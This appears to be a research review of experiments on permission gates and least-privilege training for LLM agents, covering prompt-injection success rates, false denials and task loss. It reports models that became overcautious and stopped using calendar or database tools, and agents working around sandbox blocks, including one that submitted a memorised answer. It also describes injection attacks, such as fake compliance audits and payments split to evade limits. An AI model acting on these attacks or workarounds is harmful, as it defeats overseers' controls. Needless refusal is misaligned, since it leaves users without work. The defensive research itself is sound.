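Some of the 23 refusals may have been false denials. In 26 (37%) of the 71 successful training runs with a refused call, the user had requested the refused action. If the same share applied to the 23 refusals, about 8 would be mistakes. The gate would then prevent 15 genuine violations and cause ten lost tasks, or about 0.7 lost tasks per violation prevented.

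That share is only a rough guide because it comes from successful runs of the untrained model, and failed runs may contain a larger proportion of real attacks. Yu also found the 26 mistakes in a handful of training tasks and did not identify any test task in the workspace suite where the gate wrongly refused a requested action. This suggests fewer than eight. However, the workspace rule blocks any calendar event whose title or participants the user did not specify, and people often ask an assistant to "set up a meeting about the budget" without giving a title.

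Yu ran the tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, so a run without a refusal should turn out the same with the gate on or off. If so, the ten or so lost tasks were all among the roughly 22 runs in which the gate refused a call. Either the gate refused calls that the tasks needed, or the refusals disrupted the agent's later steps. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a log of what the agent did after each refusal.

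At least one of the gate's mistakes comes from a missing word. The travel policy allows a calendar event only if the user has asked for some change, which the gate checks by looking for one of twelve request words, such as "schedule" or "update". The list omits "add", so the gate refused when a test user asked the agent to add an event. On the suite's two test tasks that require a write, the untrained model succeeded in 9 of 14 runs without the gate and in 3 with it. That is six of the roughly eight successful runs the untrained model lost in total, so the missing word could explain most of the measured loss. The same rule was also too loose, because it let an attacker's calendar event through for the control.

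### What happened to the travel suite

Training reduced completion of these two tasks more than the gate had. Even with the gate off, the trained model completed none of the 14 runs, so its success rate on travel tasks that require a write fell from 64.3% to 0.0%. It no longer created any calendar events in the travel suite. Completion across all travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, compared with 19.0% for the untrained model with the gate on.

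The model seems to have learned to be even stricter than its teacher. In at least some of those runs, the gate would have allowed the event, but the model no longer requested it. Yu attributes this to the training examples. If a tool appears mostly in rejected runs, preference training can teach the model to avoid the tool instead of teaching it when to use the tool. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the records contained 25 legitimate uses of the travel calendar. Yu also tried limiting the rejected examples for each tool to twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall completion rose to 43.9%, but the model still solved neither of the travel tasks.

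In a more controlled test, Yu used 41 points from the training runs where the agent could call a tool with either a permitted or a forbidden target. Before training, the model made the forbidden call at 56.1% of these points and the permitted one at 19.5%. Afterwards it made no forbidden calls and slightly more permitted ones (24.4%). It had learned to distinguish permitted from forbidden targets for payments and emails, but for hotel bookings and calendar events it did nothing in every case, permitted or forbidden. Some of the 41 situations had also appeared in its training pairs, so the test partly measured memory.

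When an agent never uses a tool, the gate has no calls to that tool to block, whether harmful or legitimate. On the travel suite, switching the gate on for the trained model would barely change safety or task completion, and a developer could conclude that the gate and the model work well together, even though the customer would still have no calendar entry. A fair measure of lost usefulness has to include what the agent could do before training.

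### New attacks, new tools and a second model

The gate is more useful if training fails under new conditions. Yu tested the trained model on an attack template with unfamiliar wording. Successful attacks fell from 14.3% to 1.2%, and violating runs from 37.7% to 11.0%, about the same as with the familiar wording. But although the user tasks differed between training and testing, the attackers' goals did not. A model that has learned to reject a particular fraudulent payment may not reject a new kind of request, so the attack rate in real use is probably higher than 0.4%.

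The gate had a similar advantage, because Yu knew the attackers' goals when writing the travel and workspace policies and choosing the checks those policies could use. Attacks with unfamiliar goals could lead the model to propose more bad calls and the gate to catch a smaller share of them. The experiment does not show which effect would be larger.

In another test, the model trained only on the banking and travel suites, without the workspace suite or its rules. The share of workspace runs with a violation still fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Training on all three suites lowered it to 14.1%, so most of the improvement carried over. The improvement was concentrated on tools that workspace shares with travel. Runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, and runs with a forbidden calendar event fell from 22.6% to 8.3%. For deleting files, which neither training suite includes, the rate rose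 from 3.9% to 8.3%. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a gate would add most where the agent has tools it never trained with.

A second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave similar results on safety. Training cut violating runs from 37.3% to 10.2% and successful attacks from 12.5% to zero, so the gate had no attacks left to stop in that test. With the gate on, the share of runs with a refusal fell from 36.1% to 10.6%. But task completion dropped more than it did for the 8B model, from 48.6% before training to 38.0% after. That loss of 10.6 points is larger than any loss from the gate in the table for the 8B model. The first stage of training on its own had raised completion to 52.5%, so the preference stage caused the drop.

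### When the trainer and the gate share rules

When the same rules are used to train the model and to run the gate, the gate looks less useful than it would with a model trained another way. Training on those rules leads the model to make fewer forbidden calls, which are the only calls the gate can stop. Bad calls that the rules permit may remain despite both the training and the gate.

Suppose the untrained agent makes 100 harmful calls in a given number of tasks and the rules cover 90 of them. If training removes 72% of the covered calls, roughly as in Yu's experiment, 25 remain, along with the 10 that the rules miss. The gate now catches 25 out of 35, or 71%, although nobody has changed it. (The starting figures are invented, and they assume that training has no effect on calls the rules permit.)

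Yu's banking rules have such a gap, since they permit any payment to someone already in the account's history. When *NOMOS* tested a different model behind a compiled banking gate, attackers got the agent to divert a payment to an existing payee in 8 of 288 attacked cases. Self-training would count such a run as compliant, and could even use it as a preferred example if the agent also finished the user's task. Yu's model, however, seems to have become more cautious about payments in general. Its permitted payments on the banking suite fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and some of the earlier ones were diverted payments of this kind. The assumption that training leaves permitted calls alone was therefore too pessimistic here, although the extra caution may also have stopped payments that customers wanted.

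The choice of training data can affect how much the gate adds. The version trained on successful attacks resisted attacks as well as the main version did, with 0.4% of attacks succeeding, but it broke the gate's rules in 22.0% of runs. With that model, the gate would have had more than twice as many rule violations to stop, but no more successful attacks. This would make the gate more valuable to a developer who cares about every unauthorised action, but not to one who counts only completed attacks.

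Shared mistakes are also harder to repair. A developer can put "add" on the gate's list in a minute, and the gate will then allow the event, but a model that has learned to avoid the calendar will keep avoiding it until someone retrains it. This is a good reason to follow Yu's advice to check the rules against requested actions before training, and perhaps also to have different people write the training signal and the gate.

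### Customer service, where the gate raised completion

The gate does not always reduce the number of completed tasks. Yu also trained Qwen3-8B on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, with a longer list of airline rules and no attacker. The model learned mostly by imitating a larger model's successful, rule-abiding runs. Each version attempted 20 test tasks three times each.

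| Training | Tasks completed (%), gate off → on | Writes that broke a rule (%), gate off → on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 → 30.0 | 88.5 → 18.6 |
| Airline examples | 23.3 → 30.0 | 40.9 → 7.7 |
| Airline and retail examples | 35.0 → 40.0 | 33.3 → 10.3 |

The gate reduced violations and increased completed tasks for all three versions, including the trained ones. The benchmark scores tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change often makes the task fail. Blocking the change gives the agent a chance to complete the task correctly. A gate that increases task completion is worth having even if the violations it prevents are mild.

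The gain for the trained versions was only three or four conversations out of 60, and their training data included about half of the test tasks. But the airline test avoids one weakness of the AgentDojo comparison. Yu scored violations with 16 hand-written rules, while the live gate used 10 rules that the compiler had produced, so violations could still be counted after gating, and some were. Yu also used the hand-written rules to filter the training examples, and the trained agents still attempted many violations that the gate stopped using its somewhat different rules.

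Adding a preference stage produced a model that made no changes to the database in any of its 60 conversations. It had no violations, but it completed 31.7% of tasks whether the gate was off or on, presumably the ones that needed no change.

### Injection-trained models behind other gates

No other published experiment appears to test an agent with and without least-privilege training, and with and without the gate. In the closest test, Shi and colleagues put Progent in front of Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 4.8% without the gate to 0.3% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4, which also resisted most attacks without the gate, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

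In both cases the gate stopped more than 90% of the attacks that the model had let through, close to the 97% it stopped in the main AgentDojo test, where the attack rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The benefit in percentage points was much smaller, at 4.5 for Meta-SecAlign compared with 38.9 in the main test, but it was still well above the 0.4 points in Yu's experiment. One likely reason is that the two defences were developed differently, so they had no particular reason to share the same weaknesses. Meta-SecAlign learned from examples of injected text, while GPT-4o wrote Progent's rules from the user's request and updated them as the task went on.

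Shi and colleagues also report that, across the models they tried, task completion without an attack was unchanged or slightly lower with Progent. If that held for Meta-SecAlign, the gate would offer a far better trade-off between security and task completion than in Yu's fourth cell. But the test did not include the untrained Llama model for comparison.

The missing cells cannot be filled with results from other studies, because differences in attacks and test software between studies are larger than the effect of the gate on the trained model. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports that training reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 14.7% to 1.9%, while Shi and colleagues measured 4.8% for the trained model, more than twice as high. *NOMOS* found attack success rates of up to 60.7% on individual suites for an undefended Llama-3.3-70B.

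Other studies compare training with gates but never test a gate on a trained agent. *AgentDyn* (2026) compares Meta-SecAlign with several gates that ran on GPT-4o. *INFUSE* (2026) tests Meta-SecAlign and an adaptation of Progent on agents that write shell commands, and finds a measurable security gain only from the trained model. Progent normally checks named arguments, but the adapted version had to break free-form commands into parts and compare those with a list. The result may reflect the difficulty of restricting a shell more than a weakness of gates in general, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptation. Still, a trained agent with a shell might gain little from such a gate even if it proposed many bad commands.

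Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, came close to repeating Yu's design. They wrote rules about the order and content of tool calls, and used the same rules to warn or block agents and to reward a small model during training. Training raised that model's average compliance score from 0.56 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main results for the gate come from seven other models without this training. A gate that blocked a bad call once but allowed an identical second attempt improved compliance for five of them. It slightly reduced compliance for the other two, which had started with the highest scores. That fits the idea that a gate adds less to a well-behaved agent, although the rules concerned procedure rather than authority, and the two models may differ from the rest in other ways.

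### Where attacks stop, layer by layer

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded which layer stopped each attack by capturing the traffic between agents and their models. The 900 attacked runs covered three agent products and five commercial models. The models had their usual safety training, and the products had their usual protections.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
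| The model did not carry out the attack | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent's software blocked the attack | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The model went along with the whole attack in 325 runs, and the software stopped 82 of those attacks, or about 25%. Without the software protections, attacks would have succeeded in up to 36.1% of runs instead of 27.0%. The models themselves stopped most of the attacks that failed.

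The protections included command allowlists, lists of sensitive files and limits on where the agent could write. They were general settings rather than rules for the specific task, which may be why they caught a much smaller share than Yu's gate or Progent. Han also designed the attacks to produce a spread of outcomes, so the shares are not typical rates. The line between the second and third rows is not strict, and some of the 82 could belong with the 124.

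In smaller tests, too, models attempted forbidden actions and a gate blocked them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an injected message posed as a compliance audit, and GPT-4.1-mini sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials without a gate. With a gate, it tried nine times in five trials, and the gate blocked every email. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82 of 100 runs of one type while a gate was blocking them. In one example where forbidden actions could run, the model split a transfer of 2,000 into two of 1,000, which a per-payment limit might have allowed.

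None of these models were trained for least privilege, so we can't use their attempt rates to estimate those of an agent that was. The blocked attempts do show that models with ordinary safety training still try actions that a gate needs to stop. Yu's trained model made far fewer such attempts, but it had learned from the gate's own rules and was tested against the same attacker goals it saw in training.

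## Experiments on what gates cost in completed tasks

Once an agent is trained for least privilege, whether a gate is worth having depends largely on how many tasks it keeps the agent from completing. Most experiments on this used agents without that training, but they still show why gates reduce task completion and by how much they can reduce it.

Gates most obviously reduce task completion through false denials. Suppose the allowlist has the electricity company as "City Power Ltd" and the assistant proposes a payment to "City Power". The gate refuses a correct payment, although the assistant may recover by looking up the registered name. A correct refusal can also leave a task unfinished, if the assistant gives up on the bill after the gate stops a payment to R. Dale. Other tasks get finished but take more steps and more money. A gate that hides tools can also change which tool the agent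 picks without refusing a call.

Let d be the share of tasks in which the gate refuses a call the task needed, and r the share of those tasks that the agent finishes anyway. Let s be the share of tasks lost because a correct refusal threw the agent off course, and g the share gained because blocking a bad call left the agent free to finish properly. For a gate that leaves the agent's list of tools alone, the overall loss is

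f = d × (1 − r) + s − g.

If the gate wrongly refuses a call in 8% of tasks and the agent recovers in three-quarters of those tasks (invented figures), false denials lower the completion rate by 2 percentage points, not 8. Some experiments measure d and others f, so their results are easy to misread when compared.

### Progent with three different agents

Shi and colleagues measured f on AgentDojo by running agents with and without Progent. These percentages come from the April 2025 first version of their study, so the GPT-4o result differs slightly from the later version's drop from 39.9% to 1.0%. GPT-4o wrote and updated the rules for all three agents. A general rule also allowed common read-only tools, so the gate mostly restricted actions that change something.

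| Agent | Successful attacks (%), gate off → on | Tasks completed without an attack (%), off → on | Tasks completed under attack (%), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.2 → 2.2 | 79.4 → 76.3 | 53.4 → 61.2 |
| o3-mini | 34.2 → 3.5 | 63.9 → 63.9 | 41.8 → 56.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2 → 1.0 | 87.6 → 83.5 | 75.5 → 76.8 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet already resisted most attacks, so the gate lowered its attack success rate by only 6 points, compared with 39 points for GPT-4o. But when there was no attack, Claude completed four fewer of the 97 tasks with the gate on, and GPT-4o completed three fewer.

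If only one task in 100 contained an attack, GPT-4o would lose about 8 completed tasks for each attack the gate stopped, and Claude would lose about 66. But those ratios are based on only three and four tasks, respectively. Even if all four of Claude's changes were from completed to failed, a gate with no effect would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. All of Claude's net loss was in the workspace suite, so a few poor rules may have caused it.

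Averaged across suites, all three agents completed more tasks under attack with the gate than without it, because an agent that follows injected instructions often neglects what the user asked for. With GPT-4o, completion under attack rose from 36.3% to 60.4% in the workspace suite but fell from 79.2% to 68.1% in banking. The banking loss appeared only when injected text was present, since completion without an attack was 87.5% with or without the gate. Either the refusals disrupted the agent's work on the real task, or the injected text led GPT-4o to write worse rules.

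### Rules written by people and by models

The same agent can complete far fewer tasks under a policy written by one model than under a policy written by another. Shi and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that wrote the policy. Each model wrote one policy that stayed fixed during the task and another that it could revise based on tool results.

| Policy writer | Tasks completed without an attack (%), fixed → revisable rules | Successful attacks (%), fixed → revisable rules |
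|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1 → 76.3 | 3.8 → 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.1 → 76.3 | 4.0 → 2.9 |
| o3-mini | 63.9 → 63.9 | 3.2 → 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9 → 64.9 | 2.1 → 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.8 → 64.9 | 2.5 → 13.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 → 62.9 | 3.2 → 8.1 |

Without a gate, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks, so gates lowered the completion rate by 3 to nearly 19 percentage points. With fixed rules, even the weakest writers kept successful attacks below 4%, but they were bad at predicting which calls a task would need.

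Some calls that an agent needs cannot be predicted from the request. For example, an agent collecting people's hobbies from Slack may have to follow a link that one of them posted. Letting GPT-4o revise its rules raised task completion in the Slack suite from 61.9% to 90.5%. But the text that prompts a revision can come from an attacker, and the four weaker models that wrote rules let through more attacks once they could revise them.

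The Agent Security Bench, another test of prompt injection, includes attacks that offer the agent a malicious tool. Hand-written rules stopped every attack, because a developer who knows which tools are genuine can list them. Rules written by GPT-4o let through 7.4%, mostly where a malicious tool had a name and description close to those of a real one. Both sets of rules reduced task completion under attack only slightly, from 71.1% without a gate to about 69.5% with the hand-written rules and 68.6% with GPT-4o's.

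For that result, the developer only had to say which tools belonged to the system, which is the same for every task. A person writing argument rules for each of AgentDojo's 97 requests would face the harder problem that GPT-4o faced, so the result doesn't show that people write better rules for payees and amounts.

Restricting arguments also reduced task completion less than removing whole tools did. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler defence on AgentDojo, in which a model chose the necessary tools before the task began and the agent could use only those. Completion without an attack fell to 66.0%, compared with 76.3% for Progent, and more attacks succeeded (8.4% compared with 2.2%).

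### False denials one operation at a time

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, counted false denials directly, without an agent that could retry. The system has a planner that drafts actions, a gate that approves or denies them, an executor that runs only approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the log. Jing tested it on 313 prepared cases, including 54 ordinary operations such as changing files in the agent's own workspace.

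The complete system denied 20.4% of the ordinary operations. That figure relied partly on a model of how the operating-system sandbox would behave, and a case-by-case review lowered it to 11.1%, which would be 6 of the 54. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% with no controls to 7.7% with the complete system. Without the sandbox it was 30.8%, so neither the drop in successful attacks nor the false denials can be attributed to an allowlist alone.

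For comparison, Jing asked three commercial models to apply a similar approval rule from a written prompt. Claude Opus 5 failed to approve only 1 of 30 ordinary operations, but it allowed 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rule. Jing warns that these cases were a different sample from the 313, so the comparison suggests a direction but doesn't establish a reliable difference. The samples are also small, so 6 in 54 is consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 22%, and 1 in 30 with a rate of up to about 17%.

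With an 11.1% denial rate, an agent might fail fewer than 11.1% of its tasks, because it might reword a refused command or find another way. It might also fail more, because a long task contains many operations. If each operation had an independent 11.1% chance of refusal, a ten-operation task would have at least one refusal 69% of the time. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, because a rule that wrongly blocks one kind of operation blocks it every time, so failures would probably be concentrated in a few kinds of task.

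### Fewer tools to choose from

A gate can change task completion without refusing anything. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested a proxy between agents and their MCP servers. The proxy shows each agent only the tools its role permits, and checks the role again at each call. Uppala gave three models 140 requests that their permitted tools could satisfy. The models saw all the tools in one condition, all the tools plus a written allowlist in another, and only the permitted tools in the third.

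| Model | All tools visible (%) | Written allowlist (%) | Filtered by the proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3 | 60.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4 | 19.3 | 18.6 |

Filtering helped Llama complete about 12 more requests and caused Qwen to complete 15 fewer. The proxy denied no permitted calls, so false denials did not cause any of Qwen's loss. Uppala attributes the differences to changes in which tools each model could see, and cautions against treating them as the proxy's own effect on task completion.

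A second test may help explain Qwen's result. Uppala also gave the models 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, so the right response was to make no call. Qwen made no call in 35% of cases with the written allowlist and 86% with the filtered list. The filtered list may have made Qwen less likely to call any tool, even when a suitable one was available. Llama rose only from 13% to 29%, so even with the filtered list it usually called a permitted tool that could not do the job. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases with either list. Its low success on ordinary requests may come from the same tendency not to call tools, which would have left the proxy little to change.

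For the bank, hiding `authorise_debit` might help one model choose `send_money` but lead another to tell the customer that it cannot pay bills. A log of refusals would not show this failure, because the gate refused nothing. To detect it, the developer would have to compare completed tasks with the filter on and off.

### Coding agents under stricter system policies

A larger experiment tested recent models under a different kind of restriction. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each model ran in an agent product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and unrestricted access to files and the internet. The middle policy removed only the administrator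 rights. The strictest policy also made most of the disk read-only and blocked every internet domain outside a list of 205.

These are operating-system restrictions rather than argument allowlists, so they limit what any program in the environment can do, whichever tool call started it. The list of domains comes closest to an allowlist because it blocks every domain not on it, but Davidovich and colleagues deliberately used the same list for every task. A gate with rules for each task could reduce completions less than this policy did, or more if the rules were poor.

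The strictest policy made some tasks impossible and others only harder. To tell them apart, the researchers replayed each task's official solution under the policy. Fifty of these solutions still worked. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote a new solution that followed the policy, which proved that an agent could in principle complete them. The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution. Six required writing to a read-only part of the disk, and one required a file available only from a blocked website.

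Under the strictest policy, every model completed fewer of the 82 possible tasks and cost more to run. The cost is for one attempt at each task.

| Model | Tasks completed (%), open → strictest | Cost ($), open → strictest |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 81.7 → 79.3 | 44.92 → 75.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.5 → 79.3 | 41.65 → 51.67 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.6 → 73.6 | 288.92 → 320.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.8 → 68.7 | 116.35 → 141.28 |
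| Claude Opus 5 | 76.8 → 70.7 | 196.84 → 267.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.2 → 67.5 | 22.74 → 28.09 |
| MiniMax M3 | 58.9 → 48.0 | 18.98 → 19.87 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 55.7 → 43.9 | 18.37 → 23.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.1 → 58.9 | 23.90 → 28.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.5 → 57.3 | 12.54 → 13.63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.2 → 60.2 | 28.57 → 30.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4 → 58.9 | 104.26 → 125.03 |

With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is less likely to be due to chance. They ran in the same product and completed almost the same share of tasks under the open policy, yet Sonnet's completion rate fell by 13.5 points and Opus's fell by only 4.1 points. A developer could not have predicted this from the models' scores under the open policy.

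The loss also depended on the product the model ran in. On all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its own company's product and 13.9 in Codex. The loss from an allowlist may vary just as much, so measuring it with one model in one product gives weak guidance about another model or product.

Most of the average loss came from removing administrator rights. Across the 12 models, completion on the possible tasks fell from 72.5% to 66.9% under the middle policy and to 65.1% under the strictest, so the further restrictions on files and the internet lowered completion by another 1.8 percentage points.

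The losses were also concentrated in tasks that a developer could have identified in advance. Completion fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where the official solution no longer worked under the policy, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% where it still did. In the first group, agents still completed more than three-quarters as many tasks as before, which suggests that they can often find a permitted alternative when one solution is blocked. Some agents may never have intended to use the official solution, so this is only a rough guide to r. Replaying good runs through an allowlist, as Yu recommends, would similarly identify tasks where a known solution is blocked.

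A benchmark's tests can cause part of a measured loss. In one task the agent had to build SQLite, a database program, and the official test checked only the usual system folders. Agents that could not write there built it in their own workspace, and all 36 attempts failed. After Davidovich and colleagues extended the test to check the workspace, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% under the open policy. They repaired five such tests, and the results changed for two. The table appears to use the original tests, and the repairs raise the strict policy's average by about one point.

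### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose call is blocked can retry it, look for a permitted way to do the job, ask someone, or stop. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the policy, so each restriction looked like an ordinary system error. Under the strictest policy, about a third of the runs with complete records contained at least one blocked action.

The agents' reactions depended heavily on whether the error looked temporary or final. Attempts to reach a blocked website returned a code that a program may treat as temporary. Runs that met this error averaged 10.5 blocked requests, and one run had 171. The researchers estimate that 62% of all blocked requests went to a site already blocked in the same run. The agents did not choose all of these repeats, because software that downloads packages often retries automatically. Errors for a read-only disk or a forbidden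 operation look final, and the researchers found no repeated attempts after them.

Retrying makes sense after a connection fault, and the experiments on training showed that agents can escalate to a more privileged tool if they give up on a lower-privilege one too early. But repeating an identical call that a fixed allowlist has refused only wastes money. A refusal message that makes clear a rule blocked the call, and identifies the argument that broke it, might prevent many of these retries. Progent's default message gives the reason for each refusal, but neither group compared informative refusals with uninformative ones.

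Agents often looked for workarounds when they were blocked, and this was expensive. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the open policy and again under the strictest. On a task to build the CompCert software, success stayed at about 84%, but the typical cost nearly tripled. On an image-recognition task, the cost tripled and success fell from 90% to 29%. The researchers read all 200 runs under the strict policy and attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source code because the agent could not install the usual ones.

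In a statistics task, the agents could not install a package in the normal place, so each worked around this by putting it in a folder of its own. Their calculations were nearly always right, but the task failed every time because other programs could not find the package. In 13 runs of the task that needed a file from a blocked website, the agent could not download the data but still submitted the exact expected number, possibly because the model had seen the answer in training. The official test accepted it.

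A refusal can also help an agent complete its task by showing it that it has made a mistake. Shi and colleagues tested a medical-records agent that an attacker had misled with false examples into trying to delete a database when it only needed to read one. After Progent blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code and answered the question it had been asked.

Few agents stopped early. On the possible tasks, runs that ended unusually soon rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% under the strictest policy, while runs that used up their time rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and completed but wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Persistence seems useful when a permitted route exists, but it only wastes money when there is none. Grok 4.5's spending on the seven impossible tasks rose from about $1.30 under the open policy to about $48 under the strictest, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from about $0.70 to $1.80.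 These figures come from subtracting the totals for the 82 possible tasks from those for all 89.

None of these experiments properly measured how often agents ask for help, because no user was present to answer. A run that ended with "The gate won't let me pay City Power. Is this the right company?" would have counted as a failure, even though a user could have answered in a few seconds. Automated tests may therefore overstate how many tasks a gate prevents an assistant from completing when a user is available. An agent working overnight would still fail the task, because nobody would be there to answer.

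Refusals can also affect what an agent does later. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep learning after deployment. A fixed gate judges each action by its effect, such as altering the test that scores the agent's work. The agent keeps a record of what the gate has refused, which can influence its future proposals, but it cannot use the record to change the gate. Agents with this record proposed fewer forbidden actions, even of kinds whose names they had never seen.

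So a gate may have some of the same effect as training, at least on an agent that remembers which calls were blocked. Such an agent may attempt fewer forbidden calls with the gate on than with it off, in which case counting blocked calls would understate the gate's benefit.

The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Qin and colleagues concluded from control experiments that the agents had learned to avoid the refused effects broadly, rather than learning one specific rule. They proved that learning cannot widen an agent's authority, but the proof does not rule out an agent learning the wrong lesson and becoming overcautious. They report that the gate preserved success on tasks within the model's ability. But an assistant that remembers several refused payments might hesitate over the next legitimate one, much as Yu's trained model stopped using the travel calendar.

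### Time added by the gate

Checking a call against a list takes almost no time compared with running a language model. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, Progent's checks took 0.002 seconds per task. Uppala's proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to return a filtered list of tools, and 4.4 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests. Those requests stayed on one machine, so a real deployment would add network delays.

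Writing the rules with a model takes much longer. Progent's average task took 13.25 seconds, with 4.50 seconds for the agent itself, 1.55 for producing the initial rules, and 7.20 for revising them. A bank with fixed rules would avoid nearly all of the time spent on rules, but it might complete fewer tasks, as the tests with fixed policies showed.

Records can also slow a gate. Jing's system makes decisions without a language model and logs each one. Once the log reached 50,000 lines, searching it took about 0.16 seconds in one direction and 0.68 in the other. That delay would hardly matter for a single payment, but it could add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

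### Whether a trained agent should lose fewer tasks

In principle, least-privilege training should reduce the number of tasks lost to a gate, because a trained agent tends to make the narrow calls that an allowlist permits. An untrained assistant might try to set up a direct debit for City Power and leave the bill unpaid when the gate refuses. A trained one would propose a single transfer, which the gate would allow.

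This argument applies mainly to s, the tasks an agent loses after a correct refusal, and much less to false denials of calls that every competent agent has to make. If the list has the wrong name for City Power, the gate blocks both assistants. Training can help there only by making the agent better at recovering or by leading it to choose a different permitted call first.

There is little evidence either way. Yu's trained agent lost 4.0 points to the gate and the untrained one lost 3.3, a difference well within the noise. In the Progent tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted far more attacks than the other two agents but lost slightly more tasks to the gate. This evidence is indirect because it concerns resistance to injection, not least privilege. *Permission Denied* suggests that how well agents recover from a refusal varies a good deal between models and products, but its results don't separate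 restraint from general ability.

The type of training probably matters. Yang and colleagues' training rewards retrying, so an agent that overlearned this might keep sending the same refused payment. Tu and Tu's penalty for blocked actions could teach an agent to avoid refusals but doesn't directly teach it what to do after a mistaken one. Developers could include false denials in training and reward the agent for finding a permitted route or asking the user, but none of these experiments tested that.

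Training might greatly reduce the share of tasks lost to the gate and still reduce bad calls by a larger proportion. Suppose that, in the earlier invented example, training cut attempted bad calls by nine-tenths and halved the gate's task loss, from 3% to 1.5%. A violation would then have to be about 1.7 times as bad as a failed task for the gate to be worth having, compared with 0.33 times for the untrained agent. The threshold would stay at 0.33 only if training also cut lost tasks by nine-tenths.

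## Studies of how allowlists are written

An allowlist stops tasks that should succeed if an entry is missing, and lets bad calls run if an entry is too broad. How often either happens depends on where the rules come from. People can write them, a language model can write new ones for each request, a compiler can translate them from a written policy, or a program can derive them from permissions an application already defines.

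Writing an allowlist by hand gives its author the most control. *AgentCap* (2026) wrote a policy for each benchmark domain from the tools' schemas and the descriptions of the user tasks, and froze it before the evaluation so that it could not be adjusted to the results. Some rules require the agent to gather information before it changes anything, and others stop it from holding two permissions that are dangerous together. But these policies were written with knowledge of the benchmark's tasks, and a bank writing a policy for its own agent would not know future requests in advance. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds that manual policies take security expertise and often fail to adapt to tasks that change as the agent works. A model that writes rules for each request would avoid both problems if it wrote them well.

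### Missing and excess permissions in the same list

In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write file-permission policies, using AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model receives the instruction and the environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then check whether the task can succeed under the model's policy and whether an attack can.

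In AuthBench, frontier models often left out permissions that a step of the task required, while granting access that was sensitive or that the task never used. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this happened even though AuthBench always includes an instruction to follow least privilege. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own kind of failure. Some models wrote broad lists that exposed sensitive files, and others wrote tight lists that broke the task.

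These results mean that making an allowlist stricter or looser won't always fix it. Suppose the bank assistant's list omits permission to read the bill but includes `authorise_debit`, which the task doesn't need. A stricter list might drop `authorise_debit` but would still lack permission to read the bill, while a looser one might add that permission but would keep `authorise_debit`. Adjusting strictness can fix a list only if the writer has ranked every permission the task needs above every one it doesn't.

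Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, varied such a setting and measured both types of error. The dataset contains 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments. Each description is labelled with the fewest permissions the task needs out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the descriptions and tested it on the other 100. The model gives each permission a confidence score, and the system grants those above a threshold. Noyan also had Claude Haiku 4.5 do the same task, using a prompt with six examples.

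The excess risk in this table is the total weight of the unneeded permissions granted for a task, averaged across tasks. Each permission has a weight from 1 to 3. Where a setting has three thresholds, the first applies to the riskiest permissions.

| Thresholds | RoBERTa: tasks with all needed permissions (%) | RoBERTa: excess risk | Haiku: tasks with all needed permissions (%) | Haiku: excess risk |
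|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 73 | 0.42 | 78 | 0.67 |
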